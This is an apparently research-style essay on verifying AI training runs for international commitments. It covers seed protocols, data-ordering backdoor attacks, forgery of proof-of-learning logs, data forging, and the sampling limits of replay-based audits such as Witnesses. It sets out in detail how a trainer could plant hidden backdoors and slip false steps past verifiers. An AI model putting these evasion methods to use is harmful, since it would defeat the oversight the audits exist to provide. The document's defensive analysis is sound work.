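**Penalties.** Each side could pay a deposit and lose it if it fails to reveal its number. The right amount can be hard to set, as the cryptocurrency network Ethereum shows. It uses a shared random value, called RANDAO, to choose who will add the next blocks of transactions. Participants contribute to this value in turn, and can withhold their contributions but not alter them. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (Alpturer and Weinberg, 2024) explains that someone who controls the last two turns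 can therefore choose among four outcomes, and someone with the last *k* turns among 2^*k*. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (2026) puts the money staked on the network at roughly $80 billion, and calculates near-optimal strategies for manipulators who could also profit from transaction fees or arbitrage. Manipulators who don't care about the outcome can sell the choice to others, and *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* (2025) presents a working contract for auctioning it. A deposit must therefore exceed what the outcome is worth to the highest bidder, and control of a river, for example, could be worth a great deal. *Commit-Reveal²* (2025) proposes randomising the order in which participants reveal their numbers, but with only two parties a cheat would still come last half the time.

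**An honest majority.** Cleve notes that cheats can have almost no influence on the result if they make up fewer than half of the participants. The two states could invite three neutral ones to join. Each of the five would split its number into five pieces and give one to each participant. Any three pieces are enough to rebuild a number, so if someone drops out, the others can rebuild the missing one. But three colluding participants could also rebuild the honest ones' numbers early and choose their own to get the result they want.

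**Delay functions.** A *verifiable delay function* is a calculation that is slow to run but quick to check. It takes a long time even on many computers at once, because each step needs the result of the one before. If the final seed is the output of an hour-long calculation and both sides must reveal their numbers within a minute, neither can know the result in time to decide whether to quit. Cleve's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a party can work out its fallback result before sending its next message. *Poster: RandGener* (2023) compares two such designs. Unicorn runs the slow calculation every time. Bicorn skips it if everyone reveals their number, though the last participant to reveal can then learn the result before the others. Designs like Bicorn use *timed commitments*. a16z crypto's *Public randomness and randomness beacons* explains that anyone can open these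 by doing the slow calculation. A party that drops out therefore can't keep its number from the others. This seems the best fit for two rivals with no third party they both trust, provided that neither has much faster hardware than the other expects.

**Public beacons.** A *randomness beacon* publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST runs one, and a group of organisations jointly runs another, called drand. The two states could agree to use the number that a beacon publishes at noon on a given day. This is simple, but they have to trust the operator, and after Dual_EC some governments may not want to trust NIST. The two states could also combine the beacon's number with their own contributions. If both publish their contributions before noon, neither can withhold one after seeing the beacon's number. A dishonest operator could still read the contributions and choose its number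 accordingly. A state that fears this should keep its contribution sealed until the beacon has published, but it could then quit instead of revealing it.

### Repeating the run until the result suits

A committer who has accepted a joint seed can still finish training, dislike the network, claim a power failure and ask for another seed. Suppose one honest run in a hundred produces a policy with a loophole the committer would like. A hundred runs would give it a 63% chance of finding at least one such policy, and three hundred runs a 95% chance. Rerunning could help it get any property that varies noticeably between honest runs, but not a planted vector, which is far too unlikely to arise by luck.

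Networks trained with different seeds often have similar average accuracy but disagree on unusual inputs, where a loophole would matter most. How much they disagree depends on the task. The parties could measure this before they sign by training a dozen trial networks with different seeds and comparing their decisions. If the networks agree closely even in droughts and floods, the committer has little to gain from choosing the seed.

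The cost of training also limits how many seeds a committer can try. Nobody is likely to repeat a frontier training run hundreds of times, but a network that controls a few dams might take an hour to train. Even in a large run, the committer might be able to judge a seed from the early stages and abandon the ones it dislikes, for a fraction of the cost of full runs.

The remedy is to register a single run in advance, much as medical researchers register a trial before they recruit patients. Both sides publish the fingerprint of the plan and agree to use only the first seed. Even a real power failure does not justify a new seed, because the committer can resume from the last checkpoint and the original seed will produce the same random numbers.

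Engineers also step in when training becomes unstable, for example by going back a few hundred steps and skipping some of the data. Each intervention gives the committer another choice. The plan should therefore specify exactly what triggers a change and what the change will be, and the committer should need the counterparty's consent for any other change.

### The other random choices in a run

Protecting the initial weights is not enough, because the order of the training examples can change the final network even when the data are the same. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and each example moves it a tenth of the way towards that example's target. Example A has the target 10 and example B has the target 0. If A comes first, the weight goes to 1 and then down to 0.9. If B comes first, the weight stays at 0 and then goes to 1.

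In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) used this effect to plant backdoors without altering any examples. Gradient descent uses only the average slope over each batch, so a batch of ordinary pictures can have nearly the same effect as a batch of poisoned ones. The attacker works out what the poisoned batch would do to the weights, draws 300 random selections of ordinary pictures and uses the one whose effect would be closest.

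The test used VGG16, an image classifier, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. The trigger was a flag-like pattern laid over the picture. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's chosen answer, with batches of 32 pictures.

| Training | Trigger works | Accuracy on normal pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11% | 80% |
| Poisoned pictures | almost 100% | 73% |
| Chosen batches of ordinary pictures | 91% | 78% |

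The 91% success rate is an average, and the rate varied considerably with the answer the attacker wanted (a standard deviation of 13 points). The average fell to 69% with batches of 128, and a different trigger made of nine white lines worked only 34% of the time. The attack required some pictures to appear more often than others, so a rule that every example appear exactly once in each pass through the data would have prevented this version. Still, a committer with a large budget could presumably do better than picking the best of 300 random batches. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers should be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

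The order of the data should therefore come from the joint seed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) includes a batch selector of this general kind, whose choices a verifier can replay. The seed should also determine any random changes to the data, such as how pictures are cropped. Dahiya and colleagues report that other attackers have planted backdoors by manipulating such changes. The seed should also control *dropout*, which switches off a random part of the network at each step, because a committer who chose which parts to switch off would have some influence over what each part learned.

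Reinforcement learning gives the committer even more room to plant hidden behaviour. The model produces several answers to a question, a scoring system rates them, and the update makes the better ones more likely. The model chooses each word at random according to its own probabilities. A committer that controls those choices could search a huge number of possible answers for some that score well and also contain the hidden behaviour it wants, then train on those. The model could have given any of these answers by chance, so they needn't look suspicious.

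A seed can cover all of this, but it is safer for the program to hash the seed with a label for each use, such as "dropout, step 5,000, layer 12", so that extra draws in one place change nothing elsewhere. If the program took all its numbers from one long stream, a single unnecessary draw near the start would shift every later number, and the committer could vary how many extra draws it made until it liked the outcome. Some inputs, such as ratings by human judges, can't come from a seed, and the parties have to treat these as data.

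### What to settle before anyone knows the seed

If the committer learns the seed while it can still edit the data, it can undo most of these protections. Suppose the seed determines that the example in position 7,041 of the data file will come first in training. A committer who knows this can put any example it likes there. By doing the same for every other position, it can get exactly the training order it wants, even though the shuffle is perfectly random.

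The committer could also go back to selecting among runs, without asking for a new seed. Leaving out any one example from a million gives a million slightly different datasets, and each produces a slightly different network. The committer could privately train on as many of these datasets as its computing resources allow and declare only its favourite. It could do the same with harmless-looking changes to the code or settings.

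A safe order would be:

1. The parties agree on the architecture, the training code, the settings, the generator and the rules for interruptions.
2. The committer publishes a fingerprint of all this and the root of a Merkle tree over the data, with every example in its final position.
3. The parties flip coins for the seed, or wait for the beacon.
4. The committer trains once, with random numbers derived only from that seed.

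The counterparty should send its contribution to the coin flip only after it receives the fingerprints from step 2. The committer can keep the data secret throughout.

This order stops the committer from fitting the data to the seed, but not from including poisoned examples before step 2. The counterparty also needs evidence that the committer trained from the agreed seed in step 4, because a fair coin flip gives no protection if the committer ignores the result.

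## Proof-of-learning logs and how they have been forged

To check whether the committer trained from the agreed seed on the declared data, the counterparty needs a record of the run that it can verify. Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed such a record in *Proof-of-Learning* for two other purposes, helping companies prove that they had trained a model that someone later stole and letting companies check the work of outside contractors who do part of their training.

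### What the log contains and how a verifier checks it

The trainer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a fingerprint of those examples. In the single-weight network described earlier, the weight went from 2 to 2.6, 3.08 and 3.464, and would next be 3.7712. With *k* = 2, the checkpoints in its log would be 2, 3.08 and 3.7712. To check the second interval, the verifier starts from 3.08, repeats the two steps with the recorded data and settings, and compares the result with 3.7712.

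On real hardware, the recomputed checkpoint rarely matches the logged one exactly, because of small rounding differences. The verifier therefore accepts an interval if *d*(*W*, *W*′) < δ, where *W* is the logged checkpoint, *W*′ is the recomputed one, *d* is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. Jia and colleagues express these distances as a fraction of the distance between two networks trained separately on the same data. On this scale, 0 means the weights are identical, and 1 means they are as far apart as those from two separate training runs.

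The verifier can't simply repeat the whole run and compare the final weights, because the rounding differences grow as training goes on. The team tested this with ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The weights differed by about 0.001 at most when they repeated single steps, but by about 0.96 when they repeated all 78,000 steps in one go, so the copy was hardly closer to the original than an unrelated network.

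The verifier also has to check the weights the log starts from. If the trainer began with random weights, a statistical test shows whether they could have come from the declared distribution. ResNet-20 failed this test after an average of seven training steps. If the trainer began with an existing model, that model needs its own log.

To save work, the verifier repeats only some of the intervals. It sorts those in each *epoch*, or pass through the data, by how far the weights moved, and repeats the *Q* largest, on the assumption that a forged log usually contains a sudden jump somewhere. An epoch in these tests had 390 steps, so with *k* = 100, repeating even one interval per epoch still takes about a quarter of the computation of the original run. Storage is a smaller problem here, because the network has only about 270,000 weights and its 780 checkpoints would fill a little over 800 megabytes.

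### The original security claim

Jia and colleagues claimed that forging a log would take a thief at least as much computation as training if the thief had the final weights and the training data but not the random numbers, the batch order or any earlier checkpoint.

The thief might try to run the training backwards, looking for earlier weights that would lead to the stolen ones. Checking each guess takes at least one ordinary training step, so this should take at least as much computation as training forwards. Taking bigger steps to save time made the errors too large to pass verification. When the team ran 50 steps backwards, they also ended up with starting weights that failed the statistical test. They conjectured, but could not prove, that running backwards always takes at least as much computation as training forwards.

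The thief could instead join two genuine logs, one from a short run that starts with random weights and one from a little extra training of the stolen model. This leaves a single jump where the logs meet. In the team's tests the jump was much larger than any honest update, so a verifier could find it by repeating only the largest step in each epoch, 200 steps in all. Checking 200 steps at random would have had a 1 in 390 chance of finding it. Jia and colleagues noticed that a thief who knew *Q* could hide the jump among larger genuine updates, and suggested adding some random checks.

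Finally, the thief could train a new network with an extra term in the measure of error that pulls its weights towards the stolen ones. But the log has to declare the measure of error, so a verifier would see the extra term.

### Logs that pass without real training

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) found a forgery method that needs less computation, described in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*. The forger invents closely spaced checkpoints leading to the stolen weights, then alters the training images, too slightly for anyone to see, so that training on them leaves the network almost unchanged. When the verifier repeats an interval, the weights barely move and end up within δ of the next checkpoint, because it was so close to begin with. A small discrepancy therefore doesn't prove that the logged training took place.

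The forger also needs believable initial weights. To make them, the forger draws ordinary random numbers and arranges them to be as close as possible to the stolen weights. The statistical test doesn't detect this because its result depends only on the values, not on their positions.

The table shows how many steps a forged log could have and still pass verification and take less time to make than honest training. The honest runs had 78,000 steps for the two CIFAR tasks and 20,200 for ImageNet. The faster version of the attack alters all the batches in an interval together.

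| Network and data | Basic version | Faster version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 1,000–4,000 | 1,000–6,000 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 1,300–1,700 | 1,500–4,000 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 500–3,000 | 500–18,000 |

Forging was still quicker than honest training when the forger used the slowest of four graphics chips and the honest trainer used the fastest. It also worked when the two used separate halves of CIFAR-10. But in another version, the forger trains honestly for a while and then covers the remaining distance with one altered batch, and this produced errors about eight times as large as those of an honest log on CIFAR-10.

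Congyu Fang and the original team replied in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* that the attack depends on the forger choosing *k* and δ. For CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues had set *k* = 100 and δ = 0.1, a generous tolerance. The verifier should set both numbers, and when Fang and colleagues made both ten times smaller, the attack no longer worked. They also explained that the single altered batch had failed because the forger was trying to steer 270,000 weights with a CIFAR photograph, which contains only 3,072 numbers.

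But they then presented two attacks that took less computation and were harder to stop. In one of them, the forger leaves the pictures unchanged and declares a step size close to zero. In the single-weight example, suppose δ is 0.01 and a forged log goes from 3.08 to 3.085. The verifier repeats the interval with the declared step size and gets 3.08 again. The difference of 0.005 is less than δ, so the interval passes. The forger does no training, and the attack is more than 40 times faster than that of Zhang and colleagues. It passed on both CIFAR tasks with δ = 0.008, even when the verifier checked every interval.

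The other attack exploits the verifier's practice of checking only the largest updates. The forger performs a few real updates in each epoch, with a step size large enough that the verifier will select them, and invents the rest. With *Q* = 5, the verifier never checked a false interval. The forger needs to know *Q* for this attack. A verifier can respond by checking more intervals or choosing some at random.

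To counter the tiny steps, Fang and colleagues suggest a tolerance that depends on how far the weights moved. The discrepancy must be smaller than both the logged update and the recomputed one. In the example, the recomputed weight did not move, so a discrepancy of 0.005 is too large and the interval fails. This rule rejected every forgery they tried. It also accepted, in all five runs, a network trained honestly with a step size 100 times smaller than usual.

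### How far a log can drift within the tolerance

These forgers all fabricate most of the training, but a committer could actually do the training and use the verifier's tolerance to add a little training of its own.

In the CIFAR-100 setting with *k* = 100 and δ = 0.1, a run of 78,000 steps has 780 intervals. The committer could train honestly within each interval but shift the weights by just under 0.1 before saving each checkpoint, always towards a network with an escape clause. The verifier starts each interval from the logged checkpoint, which already includes the earlier shifts, so it measures only the latest one. Every interval passes, even if the verifier repeats all 780.

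Ten such shifts add up to 1, the distance between two unrelated networks, and all 780 add up to 78. Rounding errors from honest training should mostly cancel out because they have no common direction. If 780 errors of the same size pointed in random directions, they would typically add up to only about 0.1 × √780, or 2.8.

The figure of 78 is an upper limit, since the honest training in between would undo some of the shifts. But a committer probably doesn't need to move the network nearly that far to plant a clause. It could also wait until the last interval, so that no later training would undo the change.

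Checking shorter intervals doesn't solve the problem if the tolerance shrinks at the same rate, because the total allowance is the number of intervals times δ. With *k* = 10 and δ = 0.01, the log has 7,800 intervals and the allowance is still 78. The allowance is also 78 if the verifier checks single steps with a tolerance of 0.001, which is about the largest single-step error that Jia and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. The tolerance that depends on the size of the update doesn't help either, because the honest training produces updates of normal size and the committer can hide a smaller shift among them.

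A verifier that repeated every interval could add up the discrepancies and check whether they point in a consistent direction. This would catch a crude version of the attack, but a careful committer might spread its changes across many directions or make them all at once. Making the calculations match exactly is more reliable, because δ can then be zero.

### Forgery at any price

Jia and colleagues count a forgery as dishonest only if it takes less computation than the original training. They call one that takes as much an honest forgery, since a thief gains nothing by it. This makes sense for stolen models, but a committer planting an escape clause isn't trying to save computation. It wants a log that looks valid and ends in the weights it has chosen, and a forgery that takes ten times as much computation as training would serve it just as well as one that takes less.

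Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) discuss the limit on a forger's resources in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. They observe that a forger with unlimited resources can always succeed by searching all possible training records for one that ends in the right weights. They exclude this case because, they argue, such a forger would do better to train a model honestly. No committer could complete that search, but the exclusion also covers forgeries that take more resources than training and are still within reach of a state or a large company.

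Choi and colleagues do cover such forgeries. Their definition requires a protocol to withstand any forger with a feasible amount of computing power, even if the forgery takes more computing power than it saves. A protocol can meet this definition only if the trainer cannot find a second dataset on which honest training would produce the same weights, and the verifier can detect checkpoints that did not come from the declared training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* also considers a trainer who has the true log and may want to submit a different one.

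Some of the earlier reassurances disappear if the committer doesn't care how much time or compute a forgery takes. The upper limits in the table mark the point where forging became slower than training, so such a committer could ignore them and produce longer logs with smaller gaps between the checkpoints. The compute needed to run training backwards would not deter them either. However, the backward runs did not end at the correct starting weights, and the verifier can still check for this. With a joint seed, the verifier can generate the correct starting weights and compare them one by one with those in the log, which also rules out random numbers that a forger has rearranged.

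Hiding false intervals also becomes easier, because a committer may need to falsify only one of 780. If the committer keeps the change in that interval small, a verifier that checks the largest updates will never select it. A verifier that repeats eight random intervals has about a 1% chance of finding it.

The attack that came closest to beating Chang and colleagues' defence uses a training program that secretly pulls the network towards weights the forger already has. Jia and colleagues had dismissed this attack because the log would reveal the extra term. Chang and colleagues reply that a trainer might supply a program the verifier can run but not easily read. A committer could use the same trick by privately training a network with an escape clause, then steering the declared run towards that network. To prevent this, the parties should agree on readable source code and make sure it contains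 no disguised target.

The defence doesn't transfer well to AI commitments. The verifier constructs artificial pictures that would push a network along the logged path, trains new networks on those pictures, and measures their accuracy on real ones. It then accepts the highest-scoring of several rival logs for the same model. With the largest sets of artificial pictures, the honest log scored between 1.07 and 1.41 times as high as the best forgery. With smaller sets, a forgery sometimes scored higher than the honest log. A commitment produces only one log, so the verifier has no rival to compare it with. A run on ordinary data with a few poisoned examples would presumably score well anyway.

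Choi and colleagues offer a more useful test, based on their observation that a network does unusually well on examples it has just seen and that this advantage fades as training continues. The verifier samples the data declared for each interval and checks whether the network's performance on it jumped at the right checkpoint. If the committer invented the checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the jump will be missing or too small. The researchers observed the effect in GPT-2 and in the Pythia family of language models, where it was clearer in a model with a billion weights than in one with 70 million. The checks can add as little as 1.3% to the computation of the original run.

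This test works however much computation the forger used, but it mainly detects missing training. A committer who trains on all the declared data and adds a few undeclared examples would still produce the expected jumps. Choi and colleagues accept that any check using much less computation than repeating the whole training run will almost certainly miss a log that differs from the real run in only a few examples. They describe their methods as heuristics without a proof of security.

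### Keeping the weights and changing the data

A committer can also forge a log using real checkpoints. Suppose the ministry trains its dam network on data that contains poisoned examples. After training, it could submit the real checkpoints but replace each poisoned batch in the log with a clean one that would have had nearly the same effect on the weights. Researchers call this *data forging*. Attacks that choose the order of the data also rely on different batches having nearly the same effect, but they substitute ordinary pictures for poisoned ones during training.

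Several teams had found replacement batches with small errors, and argued that a verifier would mistake these errors for rounding. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured both kinds of error in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, using four small networks trained on census data, handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews. In two of the three number formats they tested, replacing a whole batch produced an error at least 10,000 times the largest rounding error. In the third, the less precise bfloat16, the error was about 100 times the largest rounding error.

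A forgery can be harder to detect when the forger replaces only one example in a batch, as a committer with a few poisoned examples might do, because the other examples dilute the difference. The error ranged from close to the rounding error to nearly 100,000 times its size. In bfloat16, which many large training runs use, the error with batches of 100 was often the same size as the rounding error or ten times larger.

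The error depended on how badly the network was doing on the example at the time. An example the network already handles well hardly affects the weights, so the forger can easily find a substitute, but one it gets wrong has a strong effect that is hard to imitate. A poisoned example affects the weights most while the network still gets it wrong, so the batches that matter most for planting a trigger should also be the hardest to disguise. Since the committer has to disguise every use of the example, a few conspicuous batches could reveal the poisoning. Suliman and colleagues did not test poisoned data, however, and a committer might choose examples with this check in mind.

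The verifier needs to know how much rounding error to expect. For the digit classifier, the team found errors of about 10⁻⁸ when they repeated training on the same type of graphics chip, and 10⁻⁷ when they switched between two types. With settings that eliminated the errors on the same type of chip, switching types produced errors of about 10⁻⁶. A verifier that measured only its own type of chip and set the tolerance δ to 10⁻⁸ would reject an honest trainer who used the other type. A larger tolerance would avoid this but make forgery easier.

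Exact data forging, which swaps training data for different data with exactly the same effect, would pass even a check with zero tolerance for error. Suliman and colleagues proved this kind of forging impossible for fully connected networks that train on one example at a time. With larger batches, two different batches can have exactly the same effect if the network's first hidden layer is small enough. The researchers constructed pairs that matched to within rounding error, but the replacements were not valid images because their pixel values were not all whole numbers from 0 to 255. They conjecture that finding a valid replacement is computationally infeasible.

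This protection may be weaker for other kinds of data. If a dam network accepts gauge readings with many decimal places, far more replacement batches count as valid. The parties could reduce the risk by rounding every reading to the nearest centimetre before training.

### Why commitments have to come first

Fang and colleagues explain why nobody has proved a proof-of-learning scheme secure. One obstacle is choosing the tolerance. They prove that there is a smallest tolerance for accepting any given proportion of honest steps, but to calculate it the verifier would need to know how rounding errors behave throughout training, which depends on the hardware, the software and the current weights. A tolerance that accepts nearly all honest steps and rejects nearly all forged ones may also not exist.

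Another obstacle is choosing which intervals to check. A partial check is as good as a full one only if any false update is certain to make at least one of the selected intervals fail. Choosing such intervals would require understanding which updates a network needs to reach its final state, which is an open question in optimisation research.

It is also unclear whether someone who has the final weights can use them to find a valid training path with less computation than training takes. Theory doesn't settle this, because training a deep network can end at many different sets of weights and reach each by many paths. The experiments suggest that it is hard. The team trained ResNet-20 repeatedly with different random numbers, and the final weights were about 71 units apart, although each set of weights had a length of only about 55. When they tried to steer a new run towards an existing network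 by choosing its training examples, no example moved the weights closer. The experiments don't rule out that a committer could find a valid path within its budget, even if that took more computation than training.

Since learning theory offers no proof, Fang and colleagues turn to cryptography and recommend that trainers submit timestamped fingerprints of all their data with the log. A forger then has to prepare the data for every step before submitting the log, without knowing which intervals the verifier will ask about. This makes forgery harder for a thief with little time, but a committer can take as long as it likes to complete its forgery before submitting anything.

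Fingerprints constrain a committer only if they are recorded before training. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggests that the trainer fix the settings and batches at the start and that the chip's firmware record the fingerprint. The trainer doesn't know the final weights at that point, so it can't construct a false log that ends in them. Choi and colleagues add that the parties should fix the random numbers for the initial weights and the order of the data. The approach is harder to apply to reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its own training data as it learns.

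The fingerprints must also come before the coin flip, so that the committer can't choose data to suit the seed. If the parties keep to that order, only one path from the first weights to the last is correct, apart from rounding. The committer can then depart from it undetected only by staying within the tolerance or by cheating in an interval that nobody reruns.

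## Logs fixed during training and checked by random replay

Liu and Sharma's system, Witnesses, writes the log while the model trains and immediately replays a few randomly chosen steps to prevent later forgery. They built it for research, not for commitments. One machine-learning conference alone received 60,000 submissions in 2026, and readers mostly have to trust each team's account of what data its model was trained on. Researchers can use Witnesses to support these accounts and post their runs on a public leaderboard.

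### What a model's memory can and cannot reveal

The earlier memory test by Choi and colleagues measures how much better a network does on data it has supposedly just seen than on held-out examples, and checks for a jump in that difference. It is good at detecting when declared data was left out of training. In tests on GPT-2, sampling 1% of the declared data was enough to detect even small omissions.

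The memory test misses added data because a verifier can only try examples it knows about. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 for 18,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 1,000, and secretly added data to one of the 18 segments. They added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% computer code. The memory test found nothing unusual. However, the weights moved further than usual in that segment, so a verifier would have known where to look, and retraining the segment exposed the addition. But a trainer can make the movement look normal by also leaving out some declared data. Choi and colleagues concede that their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors.

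### How Witnesses records a run

A program running alongside the training code makes a record of every update.

1. Before the update, it takes fingerprints of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data.
2. After the update, it takes fingerprints of the new weights and optimiser state.
3. It hashes these fingerprints together with a secret and turns the result into a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is 0.01 or less, it replays the step.
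4. For a replay, it restores the old state, runs the declared update on the declared batch and compares the result with the fingerprints from step 2.
5. It adds a hash of the previous record and signs the new one with a key that it uses only once.

The program draws the random number after it has recorded the result, so the committer can't learn in advance which steps will go unchecked and cheat only on those. Changing an old record would break the chain of hashes. Each update must also start from the weights that the last one produced, and the finished network must match a checkpoint in the record. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system that does not yet require the recorded segments to join up, and acknowledges that a trainer could therefore record one run and submit the model from another.

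The replay uses the same hardware and compiled code as the original step, so the two results should agree almost exactly. This leaves much less room to hide changes among rounding errors than a proof-of-learning log does.

Hashing billions of weights after every step would be slow, so Witnesses first compresses them with a *projection*. Suppose one row of weights is (3, 1, 4, 2). Multiplying each weight by 0.5 and adding the results gives 5. Changing any single weight changes this sum, so a cheat has to change at least two to keep it at 5, for example by raising the 3 to 4 and lowering the 1 to 0. With *l* such sums, each using its own random multipliers, a hidden change must alter at least *l* + 1 weights in the row. Witnesses computes such sums for every row of every weight matrix and hashes them.

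A single hash covers the whole optimiser state. Each data batch gets an exact hash, plus a hash for every short passage of its text, so anyone can check later whether a given passage was in the training data. A counterparty could use the passage hashes to search for a trigger, but only if it could guess the wording.

### Measured cost and detection

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. With 1% of updates replayed, training a 2-billion-weight model split across two graphics chips took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times the memory. In a smaller model, most of the extra time went into copying the optimiser state out of the chip's memory and writing the record. The verifier reads the record as it arrives, without repeating any training, and its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the run.

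To test detection, the team inserted undeclared text into the training data, removed declared text, or swapped one for the other. Witnesses caught nearly every attack that was large enough to plant a backdoor, judging by published estimates of how much poisoned text this takes. It also caught the insertions that the memory test misses. However, the team spread each attack evenly over the run, which gave the random checks many chances to find it, whereas a committer could concentrate its cheating in a few steps.

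### The arithmetic of sampled checks

If the program replays a share *p* of the steps and *k* steps are false, the chance that it misses all the false steps is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The table gives this chance for *p* = 1% and the share of steps the program would have to replay for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

| False steps | Chance of escaping a 1% check | Share to replay for 95% detection |
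|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 90% | 26% |
| 50 | 61% | 6% |
| 250 | 8% | 1.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this formula on small networks with up to 500,000 weights. They faked part of each run and checked ten random segments. When a tenth of the run is faked, the formula predicts that at most 35% of faked runs will pass. In the tests, between 31% and 49% passed, depending on the network. The highest figure was mostly due to unlucky draws, but one run passed because a checked segment was only partly fake and the tolerance was loose. If a trainer tampers with a single segment, "for example to plant a backdoor", they put the chance of detection at 1.5% to 12%. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, consider an auditor who checks 10 of 200 steps. They put the chance of detection at 5% for one false step, 23% for five and 41% for ten.

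When checks are uniformly random, the chance of catching a single false step equals the share of the run replayed. Using longer segments or a more sophisticated log doesn't change that chance.

The chance of catching an escape clause depends on how many false training steps it takes to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes. If each document were in a separate batch, replaying a random 1% of batches would catch the cheat 92% of the time. But a committer controls the batches and can put several poisoned documents in each, which leaves fewer false steps to catch.

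There may be a limit to how few training steps the poisoned data can be packed into. Souly and colleagues resumed the training of a language model with 6.9 billion weights and put poisoned text in every batch, every second batch or every fifth. Whether the poisoning worked depended mainly on the total number of poisoned examples, but the model needed more of them when they were packed densely. The researchers suspect that a model must take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data to learn the behaviour. If 20 such steps are enough, a check that replays a random 1% of all steps would miss the clause 82% of the time, falling to 37% if 100 are needed.

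A committer can plant a backdoor without using data, by editing the finished weights, as Choudhary and colleagues and Eggen and colleagues do. If the committer makes such an edit during the last update of a recorded run, only one step is false, and random replay misses it 99% of the time.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

For direct edits, Liu and Sharma's theorem is much weaker than the simple formula. A replay compares the whole optimiser state, so it will almost certainly expose undeclared data, which changes the optimiser's running averages. The chance that undeclared data escapes detection is therefore at most 1 − *p* per false step, as in the table. But a replay checks the weights only through the projection and one weight chosen at random. A committer could leave the optimiser state alone and edit the weights directly, in a pattern that doesn't change the projection.

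Under the theorem, each false step then has at most a 1 − *pG*/*N* chance of escaping detection, where *N* is the number of weights in the network and *G* is the smallest number of weights that a hidden change must alter. If *p* is 1%, *N* is 2 billion and *G* is 1,000, the guaranteed chance of detecting each false step is one in 200 million. The theorem's overall limit uses this weaker guarantee because it has to cover every kind of cheating.

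In theory, a committer can hide a change by designing the edit it wants and then subtracting the part that would affect the projection. Liu and Sharma tried this on a model with 100 million weights, using an optimiser to change the model's output on chosen texts while preserving its ordinary behaviour. The projection still exposed every edited model they report, at a tolerance of about one part in 100,000. When they designed edits to evade the projection, they also found it hard to change the chosen outputs without damaging the ordinary ones. This is encouraging, but a committer with more time might find a better attack. Comparing all the weights during each replay would presumably catch changes that the projection misses, but it would need some extra memory.

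The theorem also assumes that the committer gets only one attempt. The verifier issues a new number for each run and treats an abandoned run as a failure, because otherwise a committer could keep retraining until the random checks missed its false steps. Liu and Sharma add that such retraining would be impractical because it would take 100 full training runs on average. That figure is right for about 460 false steps, which have a 1% chance of all escaping the checks, but a committer with one false step will usually escape detection on its first attempt.

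### Catching a handful of false steps

The most direct remedy is to replay more of the run. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false step, the two river states would have to repeat 95% of the run, which nearly doubles the computation. They could easily do this for a small dam network, but for a very large model the extra computation would be a serious burden.

Replaying the end of the run in full and sampling the rest would take less computation. A clause planted early has to survive the training that follows, and Souly and colleagues found that at least 1,700 further steps on clean data weakened their backdoors. In a run of 100,000 steps, replaying the last 5,000 would add about 5% to the computation. But the backdoors faded slowly and at different rates, and Goldwasser and colleagues showed with their extra layer that some can withstand ordinary training altogether.

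The verifier could also concentrate on steps that look suspicious. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how much the error changed and how far the weights moved, then make most of their checks among the top 15%. In 200-step runs with a 7-billion-weight model, this group contained 60% of the steps in which the trainer had quadrupled the step size, but at most 20% of those in which it had skipped the update. With a smaller model, targeting cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two step-size attacks but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. The team set the number of checks using knowledge of which steps were false, which a real verifier wouldn't have. The method could also help a committer that knows the ranking rule, because an inconspicuous clause would draw fewer checks than under purely random sampling.

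*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) divides the computation into blocks and argues that a client needs to verify only the block where the data enters the network to guard against poisoning. Checking that block in every step should expose undeclared data with a fraction of the computation of a full replay. It would not expose an edit to weights elsewhere in the network.

The same paper argues that sampling deters cheating better than the percentages suggest, because being caught once destroys trust for good. That may be true of a company with many customers. But with a 1% chance of detection, cheating is a bad bet only if the committer would lose more than 99 times what it stood to gain. A state that badly needs water in a drought might accept much worse odds.

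### Whether the trust assumptions hold against a state

The committer could also attack the program that draws the random numbers and signs the records, since it runs on the committer's own machine and contains secret keys. A committer that extracted the keys could sign a false record or work out in advance which steps the program would replay. Liu and Sharma protect the keys with *white-box cryptography*, which scrambles a program so that even someone who can watch it run should be unable to extract its keys. They call this an engineering assumption.

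White-box cryptography has a poor record. In a 2021 contest, entrants tried to protect a program that produces digital signatures, and attackers broke every entry within two days (*How Not to Protect Your IP*, 2021). A verifier could issue a freshly scrambled program for each run, but a large training run lasts much longer than two days. The program also shares a Python environment with the committer's code. Liu and Sharma describe their protection against interference there as best-effort, and they have not had a professional security audit. They gave an AI agent, Kimi K3, eight hours to forge a valid record, and it failed.

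A state or a leading AI laboratory could put a team of specialists and stronger models on the problem for months. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* sets a more suitable standard for agreements between countries, that verification should withstand government hacking groups that attack hardware, software and supply chains. The practical version of Witnesses almost certainly does not meet that standard. It seems adequate for its original purpose, since few researchers would go to such lengths for a place on a leaderboard.

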